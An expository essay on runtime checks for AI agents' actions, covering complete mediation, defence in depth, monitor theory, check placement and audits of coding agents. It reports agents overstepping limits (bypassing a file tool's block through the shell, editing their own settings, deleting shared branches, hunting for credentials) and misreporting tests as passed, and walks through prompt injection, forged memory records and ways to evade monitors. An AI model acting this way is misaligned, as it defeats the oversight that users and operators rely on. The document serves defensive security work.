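# Defence in depth and complete mediation for the actions of AI agents at runtime

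## How an AI agent acts, and what complete mediation and defence in depth ask of it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools to take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and changing records. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests, which makes it possible to check an action before it runs. Two principles from older fields can guide how to arrange such checks. Complete mediation, from computer security, requires a check on every action, with no way to bypass it. Defence in depth, from nuclear safety, requires several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The two principles guard against different failures, though people often mention them together.

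### One turn of the loop

Take a coding agent on a developer's laptop. The developer types a request to tidy the repository and publish a status report. (A repository is a project's files together with their history. Branches are parallel versions of it, and copies of them usually sit on a server that the whole team shares.)

The harness sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers either with a message for the developer, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In a sample call from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin's (2026) description of OpenAI's coding agent, the tool is `shell`, the command is `cat README.md`, and another argument names the folder to run it in. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". The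 harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn.

In the tidying job the first calls only read: list the files, list the branches. Then the model proposes a command that deletes eleven old branches from the shared server. A check can still stop the deletion at several moments:

1. The model is still writing the call. The harness, or the company that serves the model, can discard the output.
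2. The harness holds the finished call and has not yet run it.
3. The command has started, but the program still needs the operating system to open a network connection, and the operating system can refuse.
4. The request has reached the shared server, which can reject it, for instance because someone has marked a branch as protected.

Until the last of these has passed, the deletion is an in-flight decision, meaning that the agent has proposed or begun it and someone can still prevent its effects. After that, the damage can only be repaired, for example by restoring the branch if a colleague has a copy. The status report is harder to repair, because nobody can take back a password that readers have already seen.

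The second moment does not exist for every tool. Some tools, such as web search, web fetching and code execution, can run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic explains that these tools have usually finished running by the time the developer's software sees the call. A developer who puts every check in the harness therefore cannot control those actions, and a web fetch can send data out in the address it requests.

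*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, requires a decision before each action is executed. Errico points out that software can filter a model's text before anyone reads it, whereas a tool call has immediate and often permanent effects. Agents can also make hundreds of calls a minute, so a person reading the logs that most organisations already keep would be too late to stop them. Besides "allow" and "deny", the specification includes "defer", which suspends an action until more information or a human decision is available.

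### Four causes of a harmful action

The threat model in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a judge model, a second language model that reads each proposed action and returns a verdict, stands in for the human who would otherwise click "approve".)

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it pursues the user's intended goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, if publishing the report fails with a login error, the agent may search the laptop for another credential that works. Anthropic has logged a similar incident. The agent may also make a mistake, such as taking a colleague's branch for one of its own. Prompt injection may redirect the agent, as when a file or web page it reads contains instructions to post the project's passwords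 to an outside address. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice at the time of writing.

The branch deletion also resembles a real case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, matched a pattern against their names and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies.

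Telling these causes apart is hard, since an overeager action tends to look like good problem-solving. A check on the action doesn't need to identify the cause, because it compares what the agent is about to do with what the user authorised. Sending passwords to an unknown address fails that comparison whether the idea came from a planted instruction, a blunder or a hidden goal. Anthropic designed its judge on this principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files the agent read, where an instruction might be planted.

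This argument has limits. The cause of an action affects how hard it is to check, because an attacker or a misaligned model can look for a form of the action that gets past the check, while an honest mistake does not adapt. Taneja and Weber (2026) built a rule-based check for agent commands, and state in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that they do not assume an adversary who knows the rules and writes commands to evade them. They also note that a check on actions cannot detect harm that never becomes an action. If the agent tells the developer that all the tests pass when it never ran them, there is no call to block. Some harm also arises only from a sequence of actions. In Errico's example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email outside the company. Policy permits each step, but together they leak the data.

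### Complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers with many users. The third is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This included access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also said designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check. When a developer clicks "always allow" for a kind of command, the agent's harness stores such a result. The approval may have been sensible for the command on the screen but wrong for the next one of the same kind.

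Three years earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described the mechanism that such a principle needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access, so that a wall around the machine was no help. (A coding agent is in a similar position. It normally works with the developer's own credentials.) The panel's answer was a reference monitor, which compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. It has to satisfy three requirements:

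- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a machine then in use, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself were counted as the monitor, the monitor would be 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify.

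Coding agents face much the same dilemma. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that the checks on file paths sit inside individual tools. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocks writes outside the project folder even when the user has turned off approval prompts, but a shell command can still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. These runs show that an agent can get around the file tool's check, though five are too few to estimate precisely how often it would.

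Tampering is also a problem. With prompts off, all three agents could write to their own settings files, though Li and colleagues did not show that the programs then adopted the changes. Taneja and Weber say that their own check, which runs on the same machine as the agent, only partly meets Anderson's requirement of tamper-proofness, because an agent with a shell could edit the configuration that installs the check. The third requirement is harder for a judge model to meet, since nobody knows how to test a large language model completely. This doesn't rule out using one, but its verdicts will sometimes be wrong, so there should be another safeguard in case it fails.

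### Defence in depth

The idea of backing up one safeguard with another has a military origin. In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian traces the term to the linked trench lines of the First World War, which were meant to contain an enemy who broke through the front. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. It seems that the term "defense in depth" was first used for safety in 1958, also at Hanford. A year earlier, a government report on reactor accidents, quoted in NRC (2016), had argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached".

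Usage has varied since then, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, observe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one of the fuller statements. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels: prevent abnormal operation, detect and control it, contain the accidents that the designers planned for, manage those they did not plan for, and limit the harm once radioactive material has escaped. No failure at one level should spread to the next, and for this the levels must be independent. A fire that both starts an accident and disables the equipment for dealing with it defeats two levels at once. (Whether layered checks on agents are independent in this sense is an empirical matter.)

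For the tidying job, the layers might be a credential that cannot delete shared branches, a fixed rule against bulk deletion, a judge model and a nightly backup. Although the backup doesn't stop any action or contribute to complete mediation, it still counts towards defence in depth because it limits the damage.

A system can have complete mediation without defence in depth, or the reverse. If a harness sends every action to one judge model and has no other safeguard, mediation is complete, but if the judge wrongly approves deleting the branches, nothing else will stop it. Another harness might have a rule, a judge and a human approval on its file-writing tool but nothing on its shell. All three layers may work perfectly while the agent changes files through the shell. The University of Vermont warns users of Claude Code about this kind of gap, since the agent's file tools and its shell both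 reach the same files and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the sandbox restricts the files and network connections a command can use, but it applies only to the shell tool. Tools that the user connects from outside have to supply their own guardrails, so the sandbox would not restrict a status report sent through one of them.

### Measuring a check

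Suppose the agent proposes 200 actions during the job, and the developer would refuse four of them after reviewing each one carefully. A check that stops three of the four has a miss rate (or false-negative rate) of 25%. If it also blocks two of the 196 acceptable actions, its false-positive rate is about 1%.

Both figures describe only the actions that the check sees. Coverage describes the rest: it is the share of the agent's effects that pass through a working check before they happen. If the job produces 50 effects and five of them go through an unchecked publishing tool, coverage is 90%. That sounds high, until one notices that the five are the ones that send information out of the building. So the more telling number is coverage among the harmful actions. Call it *c*, and call the miss rate *m*. The share of harmful actions that take effect is then

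(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*.

Anthropic measured a miss rate (*m*) of 17% for its judge on a small sample of 52 real overeager actions. With *c* at 90%, about 25% of harmful actions would take effect. A perfect judge would reduce this only to 10%, while raising *c* to 100% with the same judge would reduce it to 17%. Raising *c* requires mediation, because better or additional checks only reduce *m*.

Sometimes a check gives no answer, perhaps because the judge model's server is down. A fail-open system then lets the branch deletion run, and a fail-closed one blocks it. Li and colleagues tested the judge models in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of broken reply. Both tools blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Rule checks also need a default for commands that match no rule. Taneja and Weber's check used to let such commands through unclassified,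 but now treats them as general shell commands and applies the limits on that class. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal as the default because a mistake in a system that grants permission explicitly tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. In a system that lists what it forbids, a mistake lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

However, checking actions can also block acceptable ones and slow the agent down. Anthropic's judge works in two stages. The fast first stage alone misses only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocks 8.5% of acceptable ones, or about 17 in every 200. A slower second look at whatever the first stage flags cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4%, less than one in 200, but raises the miss rate to the 17% above. Taneja and Weber's check uses no model and takes a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call, or about 14 seconds over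 200 calls. A judge model that reasons before it answers will generally take longer. To spare routine work that delay, Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project from the judge, which leaves those actions unjudged. Taneja and Weber argue, without measuring it, that operators end up switching off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, and the control then checks nothing.

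## What theory says a check made during a run can enforce

The theory of what a runtime check can enforce is older than language-model agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps, remembers them and halts the program if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections work this way. The monitor can't analyse the program's code, foresee its later steps or look at runs that might have happened instead.

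Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step repairs the violation.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps, so the violation shows in some finite opening stretch (a prefix) of the run.

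A monitor can enforce "never delete a protected branch" but not "a customer who has paid eventually gets the service", because however long the customer has waited, the service may still arrive. The monitor can keep the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. A few safety properties can't be enforced either, such as the rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because a monitor can't stop time from passing.

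### A monitor with two states

Schneider's own example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. For the agent that tidies a repository and publishes a status report, the rule might be "no network send after reading a secret file". Two states are enough to enforce it:

```
start --> [ no secret read ] -- reads a secret file --> [ secret read ]
             |         ^                                  |        ^
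             +---------+                                  +--------+
           any other action                          any action but a send
```

The right-hand state has no arrow for a send, so the monitor stops any send that the agent proposes there. Here is a short run:

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in the project | no secret read | allow |
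| 2 | Post a draft report to the team's status page | no secret read | allow |
| 3 | Open the password file to see why a login failed | no secret read | allow, and change state |
| 4 | Correct a typo in the report | secret read | allow |
| 5 | Post the corrected report | secret read | stop |

Steps 2 and 5 post to the same page and differ only in what happened before them, so a check that looked at each call alone would have to treat them alike. One bit of memory is also enough to handle Errico's example of the customer records and the outside email.

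Most harnesses would refuse the call at step 5 rather than kill the agent. They would tell the model, which would then try something else. Schneider considered monitors that notify the program this way and concluded that notifying it does not change which rules they can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, redid the analysis for agents that use tools. A gate that allows or blocks each call before it runs can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can detect using its memory (leaving aside the degenerate rule that permits no run at all). If its memory includes counters, it can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient.

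Schneider also points out that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all of their safety properties, and adding one never stops another from enforcing its own. But each added monitor means more refusals, and a monitor that refuses every action satisfies every safety property.

The monitor enforces the rule as written, which may not be the rule its writer intended. Ray shows that in a rule language with two counters that can go both up and down, no algorithm can always tell whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Such an algorithm does exist for counters that only go up, which are all that caps and quotas need. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, tries to prove in the proof checker Lean that a policy has the properties its writer intended.

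### Why delaying an action adds power

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, extended the monitor so that it can suppress or insert actions as well as stop the program. Their edit automaton sits between the program and the world, and they require that its output always obey the rule (soundness) and that it preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule (transparency).

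One example in the literature is a market where a customer takes apples and pays for them, and every taking needs a matching payment. If the customer takes the apples before paying, a halting monitor has no good option. If it allows the action and the payment never comes, the run has broken the rule. If it halts the run, it may have stopped a customer who was about to pay. An edit automaton suppresses the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together.

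The same trick works more generally, since the monitor can hold back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then release what it held. For runs that end, Ligatti and colleagues prove that this enforces any rule that a computer can check on a single run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) later extended the theory to runs that may go on for ever. There the guarantee covers only infinite renewal properties, roughly the rules that a good run may break for a time but always returns to obeying. These include every safety property and some others.

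There is a catch, and it matters a lot for agents. If each action has to go out before the monitor considers the next one, and the program may propose actions in any order, the extra power disappears and only safety properties remain. Ligatti and colleagues expect this in interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they can continue. An agent is such a program much of the time, since it reads the output of one command before it chooses the next. A monitor can hold an outgoing email while the agent carries on, but it can't hold a web search whose results the agent is waiting for. (Deferral in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) relies on this distinction to hold an agent's effects until a decision.)

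### Information flow and intent

The report posted at step 5 reveals something about the password if it would have read differently had the password been different. For example, an agent could leak one bit by choosing between "Report attached" and "Attached is the report", and neither sentence looks suspicious. A single run contains only one password and one report, so it can't show whether a different password would have changed the report. Information flow is a property of sets of runs, and Schneider concludes that no monitor of a single run can enforce its absence exactly.

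In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule. For example, once the agent has read the password, the two-state monitor blocks everything the agent tries to send, so no later message can carry the password. The monitor therefore also blocked a harmless correction in step 5.

A check made during a run cannot enforce the user's intent, for the simpler reason that usually nobody has written it down. When a user says "clean up old branches", the log of the run does not record whether that includes the copies on the shared server. A rule such as "no deletions on the server" can stand in for intent, but it will sometimes fail to match what the user meant in a given run.

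Ray's test separates what an action reveals from what its context reveals. It used 123 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work. Each task supplied a pair of identical tool calls with identical instruction text. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A check that sees only the action has to score both the same, so it can do no better than chance. With the context included, a judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50% for a 0.5-billion one. So a good enough judge can often identify who gave an instruction, at least in pairs built to isolate that difference, but this doesn't establish what an ambiguous instruction meant.

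For this reason Ray states the exact guarantees relative to predicates that somebody else answers correctly. Take the rule "never email personal data to an address that is not on the approved list". Software can look up the address, but "contains personal data" needs a judge model, and if the judge is wrong the gate faithfully enforces the wrong thing. Ray also applies a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma: for a given miss rate there is a lowest attainable false-positive rate, and no ensemble or extra rule that uses the same information can beat it. Past that point a check improves only if it gets to see more. (The result assumes that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent proposes next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one gate, the gate prevented 34 successful attacks, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place.)

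### When things change after the check

A monitor's verdict applies to the moment of the check. Suppose the agent finds at 2:00 that a branch called `old-report` holds no unmerged work. At 2:03 a colleague pushes a day's work to it, and at 2:05 the developer, relying on the 2:00 listing, approves the deletion. The command is the same, but it now destroys the colleague's work. Security engineers call this flaw time of check to time of use. An attacker can also cause it by swapping a file, a web page or a command's arguments between the check and the action.

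The remedy is to bind the approval to the exact operation, including the state it relies on. For example, the approval could allow deleting `old-report` only if it still points to the version the agent inspected. The server can then compare the versions and delete in one step. Fixing the arguments is not always enough. After a run of `publish.sh` is approved, anyone who can write to the folder can still change what the script does. The approval has to cover a fingerprint of the script's contents as well, or the harness has to run a copy it saved at the time of the check.

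Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first study of this flaw in agents. They looked at checks by the agent itself, as when it reads a calendar and then acts on what it read, and not at approvals by a monitor. From AgentDojo they took 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls, and by hand they labelled 56 as open to the flaw. They then tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage check-then-act plans reduced the vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
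- A detector that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two risky calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer stops to think in between.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three on 66 tasks. The study counted openings rather than successful attacks. A program waiting for the remaining gap of 0.07 seconds may well be fast enough to use it. Fusing helps most against accidents like the colleague's push.

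Few papers cover this flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only one other paper on it, which found the same race in ten open-source browser agents. Web pages are a difficult case because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Information flow cannot be decided within one run, but it is still possible to prove properties of all runs in advance. Dongol (2026) proves such properties for agents under a monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, with definitions and proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle.

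It is hard to define a leak. Forbidding any flow of private data to outsiders is too strict, since an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Counting every obeyed injection as a breach is also too strict. If an attacker emails "send me your calendar" and the agent complies, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A pair of possible values for a secret leaks if the attacker, sending the same content in both cases, observes something different depending on which value is true. The agent is relatively secure if every pair that leaks from it also leaks from the reference agent, possibly in response to different content. The agent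 meets this definition in the calendar case, but fails it if the injection adds "and include the password reset code", because no email makes the reference agent reveal that code.

The main theorem concerns a fence, a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that the fence makes every plan relatively secure, provided that each injection is a single call, that the points at which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The fence is Schneider's two-state monitor, triggered by reading untrusted content instead of a secret file.

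Dongol also works through 25 small test cases. These are some of the verdicts:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | The monitor refuses every injected send |
| Withdraw it after that read | Leaks | An injected send can come first |
| Allow one send, which the plan uses before the read | Secure against injected sends | No send remains |
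| Allow one send, which the plan uses after the read | Leaks | The injection can use it first |
| User approves the next send, whatever it contains | Leaks | The injected send can use up the approval |
| User approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker sees timing | Only the approved message can go out |
| Tag private data and block sends that carry the tag | Secure if refusals stay hidden | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
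| Same tags, but the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on a model's answer | Leaks | Neither digit carries a tag, yet the choice reveals a bit |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | Leaks | A worst-case model obeys it anyway |

The approval rows give a formal reason to bind an approval to exact arguments. The two rows on tags show that a stand-in for information flow can block an innocent message in one case and miss a leak in another. Some other "secure" verdicts cover less than the word suggests. An allow-list of web addresses passes against the two injected emails in its test case, but Dongol describes a third email that leaks one bit of the secret by fetching a permitted page for one value and a forbidden page for the other.

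Relative security also guarantees less than it may seem to. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a secret and answers "right" or "wrong". Relative security then permits an injection that extracts the whole secret at once, because for any two possible values, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case. Relative security also does not combine the way safety properties do. In one of the test cases, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent that can do both leaks. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure, if the reference agent used that tool to reveal the same information by design.

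The proofs make seven assumptions about the deployment. Trusted software carries out the plan, so the model can't skip or alter steps. The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, and content enters its context only after the monitor has allowed the read. The attacker doesn't see refusals, nor the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. A new session erases everything the model retained from untrusted content, and the attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted.

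In a published attack on ChatGPT, a web page got the model to store an instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction returned in every later conversation. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence that gives tools back at each new session does not help, because the memory brings the instruction back too. The fence works if it treats the memory itself as untrusted content.

The theorems mostly don't apply to coding agents. Dongol requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, and excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because the reference agent would then have no plan to follow. This excludes the repository-tidying agent, which chooses each command after reading the output of the last. The theory is also about leaks, so it doesn't cover the deletion of eleven shared branches, which leaks nothing.

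### Whether every action reaches the monitor

All of these guarantees assume that the monitor sees every action it is supposed to control. Schneider states this assumption, along with the requirement that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The two-state monitor works only if nothing can leave the machine without counting as a send, and Schneider notes that some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A coding agent can send data by posting to a page or pushing a branch, but also by fetching a web address with the password in it or installing a package whose setup script opens its own connection. Even listing the branches on the shared server sends a request, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts as a send.

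A proof can't reveal a path that its model leaves out. A theorem about Gemini CLI's file tool would still have been true when the agent in Li and colleagues' tests bypassed that tool through the shell. To find such a path, somebody has to inspect the particular harness and list every route by which an action can take effect.

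## Where checks can be placed, and what each place can see

The agent that tidies the repository publishes its status report by writing a short Python script, `upload.py`, and proposing the command `python upload.py`. Normally the script posts the report to the team's status page. But suppose someone has left a comment in the project's issue tracker telling agents to send "diagnostics" to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The script now posts `.env`, the file where the project keeps its passwords, to that address. The command is identical in both cases, so whether a check can stop the upload depends on where the check is placed.

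### One upload, from prompt to server

The table follows the upload along its path. The last row applies when one agent gives work to another.

| Place | What a check there can see | What it can't see | How an action gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the model | The issue comment, before the model reads it | Whether the model will obey | An attacker rewords the comment or uses a source that nobody filters |
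| The plan | "Publish the report", and any steps the agent lists | The script, which doesn't exist yet | The agent departs from its plan |
| The tool call, in the harness | `python upload.py`, the user's request and the conversation | What the script does, unless the check also reads the script | The agent uses a tool that has no check, or one that runs on the provider's servers |
| A gateway between the agent and its tool servers | Calls to those servers, with their arguments | Anything that runs on the laptop, including this script | The agent uses the shell |
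| The operating system | Python opening `.env` and connecting to an address | Why it does so, and the data once the script has encrypted it | An attacker breaks the kernel, or the action runs on another machine |
| Outgoing network traffic | The destination and the amount of data | Which file it is, unless the filter can decrypt the traffic | The script sends the file through a permitted site |
| The receiving service | The account, the operation and the file | What the user asked for | The credential allows too much, or the attacker owns the server |
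| A handoff between agents | The message that passes on the task | What the first agent read before writing it | The second agent holds all the permissions of the first |

Content also reaches the model by routes other than the issue tracker. Text that an agent writes to its memory file becomes part of the model's input in the next session, as Li and colleagues confirmed for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They also planted a forged record in a saved conversation. When the session resumed, each harness loaded the record as a user message, in eight runs out of eight. A forged message could mislead a judge model that relies on the user's messages to learn what the user authorised, although Li and colleagues did not test this. A content filter also has nothing to find when the agent is merely overeager, for example when it uploads `.env` because it thinks an administrator needs the file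 to fix a failed login.

A plan limits what the agent does only if trusted software carries out the plan, which Dongol's proofs assume. Otherwise the agent can list one set of steps and take another.

No trick on the laptop can bypass a check made by the receiving service. If the shared server refuses to delete protected branches, it refuses whether the request comes from a file tool, the shell or a script. But in the harmful upload, the receiving server belongs to the attacker and accepts everything. The service's own check therefore protects what the service holds but can't stop leaks to strangers. Its protection also depends on how much access the credential grants. Errico describes a calendar tool with administrator access to a company's whole Google Workspace, and proposes issuing a narrow credential for each action instead.

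Handoffs between agents are easy to overlook. Errico points out that an agent that receives a task can't tell whether an attacker has redirected the agent that sent it, and suggests passing the user's original request along with the task. Li and colleagues tested three harnesses with three permission settings each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so delegation didn't reduce authority. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could also put a forged sender's name in its report, and nothing distinguished it from a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI altered the text so that the forged name couldn't pass for a real one.

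### Purpose near the model, effects near the machine

A check in the harness has access to the user's request, such as a request for a status report, and can compare it with the action the agent proposes. This comparison is limited by how much the proposed action reveals. For example, `python upload.py` shows that Python will run a script, but not what the script will do. Reading the script helps, but a script can assemble the address it contacts while it runs, download more code or start another program.

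By contrast, every program must go through the operating system to open a file or a connection, so a check there covers both the read of `.env` and the connection to the outside address, however the script disguises them. But the project's own software probably opens `.env` each time it starts, to get the database password, and the two requests look alike. A fixed rule such as "no connections to unlisted addresses" would stop the leak without any knowledge of purpose, but it would also stop the legitimate upload if the team had moved its status page last week to an address not yet on the list.

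A check that takes purpose into account also carries a risk, because it relies on text that somebody else may have written. Li and colleagues found that the judge model in Codex CLI reads tool output and the agent's own justification, and that the agent can write to the file that stores the judge's verdict. They did not try to deceive the judge. Anthropic withholds tool output and the agent's justifications from its own judge, which leaves the judge with less information. An address list at the network boundary avoids this risk because it does not use such text.

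*AARM*, Errico's proposed specification, turns this trade into four architectures. A protocol gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. SDK instrumentation is code that the developer builds into the agent's software. A kernel monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system. A vendor hook is a point at which a company that hosts an agent asks the customer's policy service for a decision. Errico rates them as follows:

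| Architecture | What the operator must control | Resistance to bypass | Context available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | The network | High | Limited | Shell commands, local files, direct web requests |
| SDK instrumentation | The agent's code | Medium | Full | Tools reached through code that nobody instrumented |
| Kernel monitor | The host machine | Very high | None | The meaning of an action, encrypted data |
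| Vendor hook | Only the policy | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Whatever the hook leaves out |

These ratings come from reasoning about the designs, not from attacks on them. The gateway's "high" rating applies only to traffic that the network forces through it. `upload.py` does not go through the gateway, so a gateway can be hard to bypass for the calls it handles and still have poor coverage.

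The operator also has to trust something different in each architecture. The gateway relies on a network with no other route to the tools. Instrumentation relies on developers to wrap every tool, including any they add later. With a vendor hook, the customer has to trust that the vendor calls it before every action, and can't inspect the code to check. Errico requires such a hook to finish before the tool has any effect, and requires the vendor to offer a setting that refuses the action if no answer comes. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a hook of this kind, with a deadline for the answer. All four architectures also depend on the tools working properly, since a check on a tool's arguments can't prevent a fault inside the tool.

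A kernel monitor alone doesn't comply with the specification, because it can't determine whether an action fits the user's request. Errico recommends it as a backstop behind one of the others. For the upload, a judge in the harness could read the script, and an operating-system rule could block unlisted addresses. If the operator controls neither the agent nor its machine and the vendor provides no hook, Errico falls back on checks in the services the agent calls.

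### What audits of agents have found

An audit lists the routes to an effect and identifies which of them have a check. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. They judged that 11 had carried over with essentially the same behaviour and that 65 were missing, mostly protections such as quotas and tamper-proof logs. They based 84 of the 116 judgements on documents and argument alone.

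They also graded eleven kinds of defence by Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor: resistance to bypass, resistance to tampering, and verifiability. Rules in the system prompt and markers around untrusted text failed all three. Training a model to rank instructions by their source earned partial credit for resistance to bypass and failed the other two. Every defence outside the model passed the first two criteria, but only sandboxes, formal policy engines and a dedicated rule language also passed the third. Hooks that intercept tool calls got partial credit for verifiability.

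The paper's full marks for hooks seem generous, given that agents in its own experiments got round a file tool's check by using the shell and could edit their own settings files. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an outside check is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers". The grades therefore describe a mechanism installed on every path, a condition somebody has to verify for each harness. The tested harnesses did not meet this condition for network access. The built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were about to contact, but a shell command reached an internal machine under all three harnesses. Network traffic from `upload.py` would avoid the check in the same way.

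Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, counted the routes open to a commercial coding agent in one session. The agent had 143 tools, 43 of them visible at the start and the rest available through a search. Takashita had the agent sort them by ten classes of effect, such as writing a file or messaging a person. He found that banning every tool with a given effect except the shell would still leave that effect possible in five classes, because the shell alone could write files, start processes, reach the network, change the repository and read secrets.

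The ban worked for the other five effects (changing an external service, publishing, messaging, starting another agent and scheduling a later action), but only because they need credentials that the shell didn't have. If someone had left a publishing password in the project folder, the shell could presumably have published too. This is limited evidence, from one session in which the agent classified its own tools by their descriptions, and the count ignores the harness's approval prompts. But the main result doesn't depend on classifying all 143 tools precisely, since anyone can confirm that a shell writes files.

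Takashita also compared two ways of looking for forbidden routes in a trading application. He planted eight, including calls to a forbidden function under another name or through a helper. A test that searched for forbidden words caught two, while a program that traced which functions could reach which others caught all eight. A rule check that looks for suspicious words in a shell command has much the same weakness as the word search. The tracing program also missed routes. On a second application, it first reported only three of the 11 exposed functions that could reach something dangerous, because it had not been built to follow one type of message or one way of importing code. An audit's list of routes can be incomplete for the same reasons as a check's.

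Even an honest, fully declared call can have effects that nobody declared, because tools contain bugs. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, matched agents' tools and the open-source software beneath them to published vulnerabilities. They built 52 cases, each with an input that met the conditions for the flaw. For example, a file-reading tool might accept a path that leads out of its permitted folder. In 51 cases they observed a harmful effect and traced how far it remained visible:

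- In 32 cases it still showed in the text that the model received.
- In 15 it entered the tool's reply, but the harness removed it or lost it in conversion before the model read the reply.
- In four it never appeared in the tool's result. The effect existed only in the running program, a file or some outside system.

A monitor that reads what the model reads would find no evidence of 19 of the 51 effects (37%). One that reads the raw tool results would still find no evidence of four. Both monitors would run only after the effect had happened. A check before the tool call would need to recognise the dangerous input, and a check in the operating system could catch the tool opening the wrong file.

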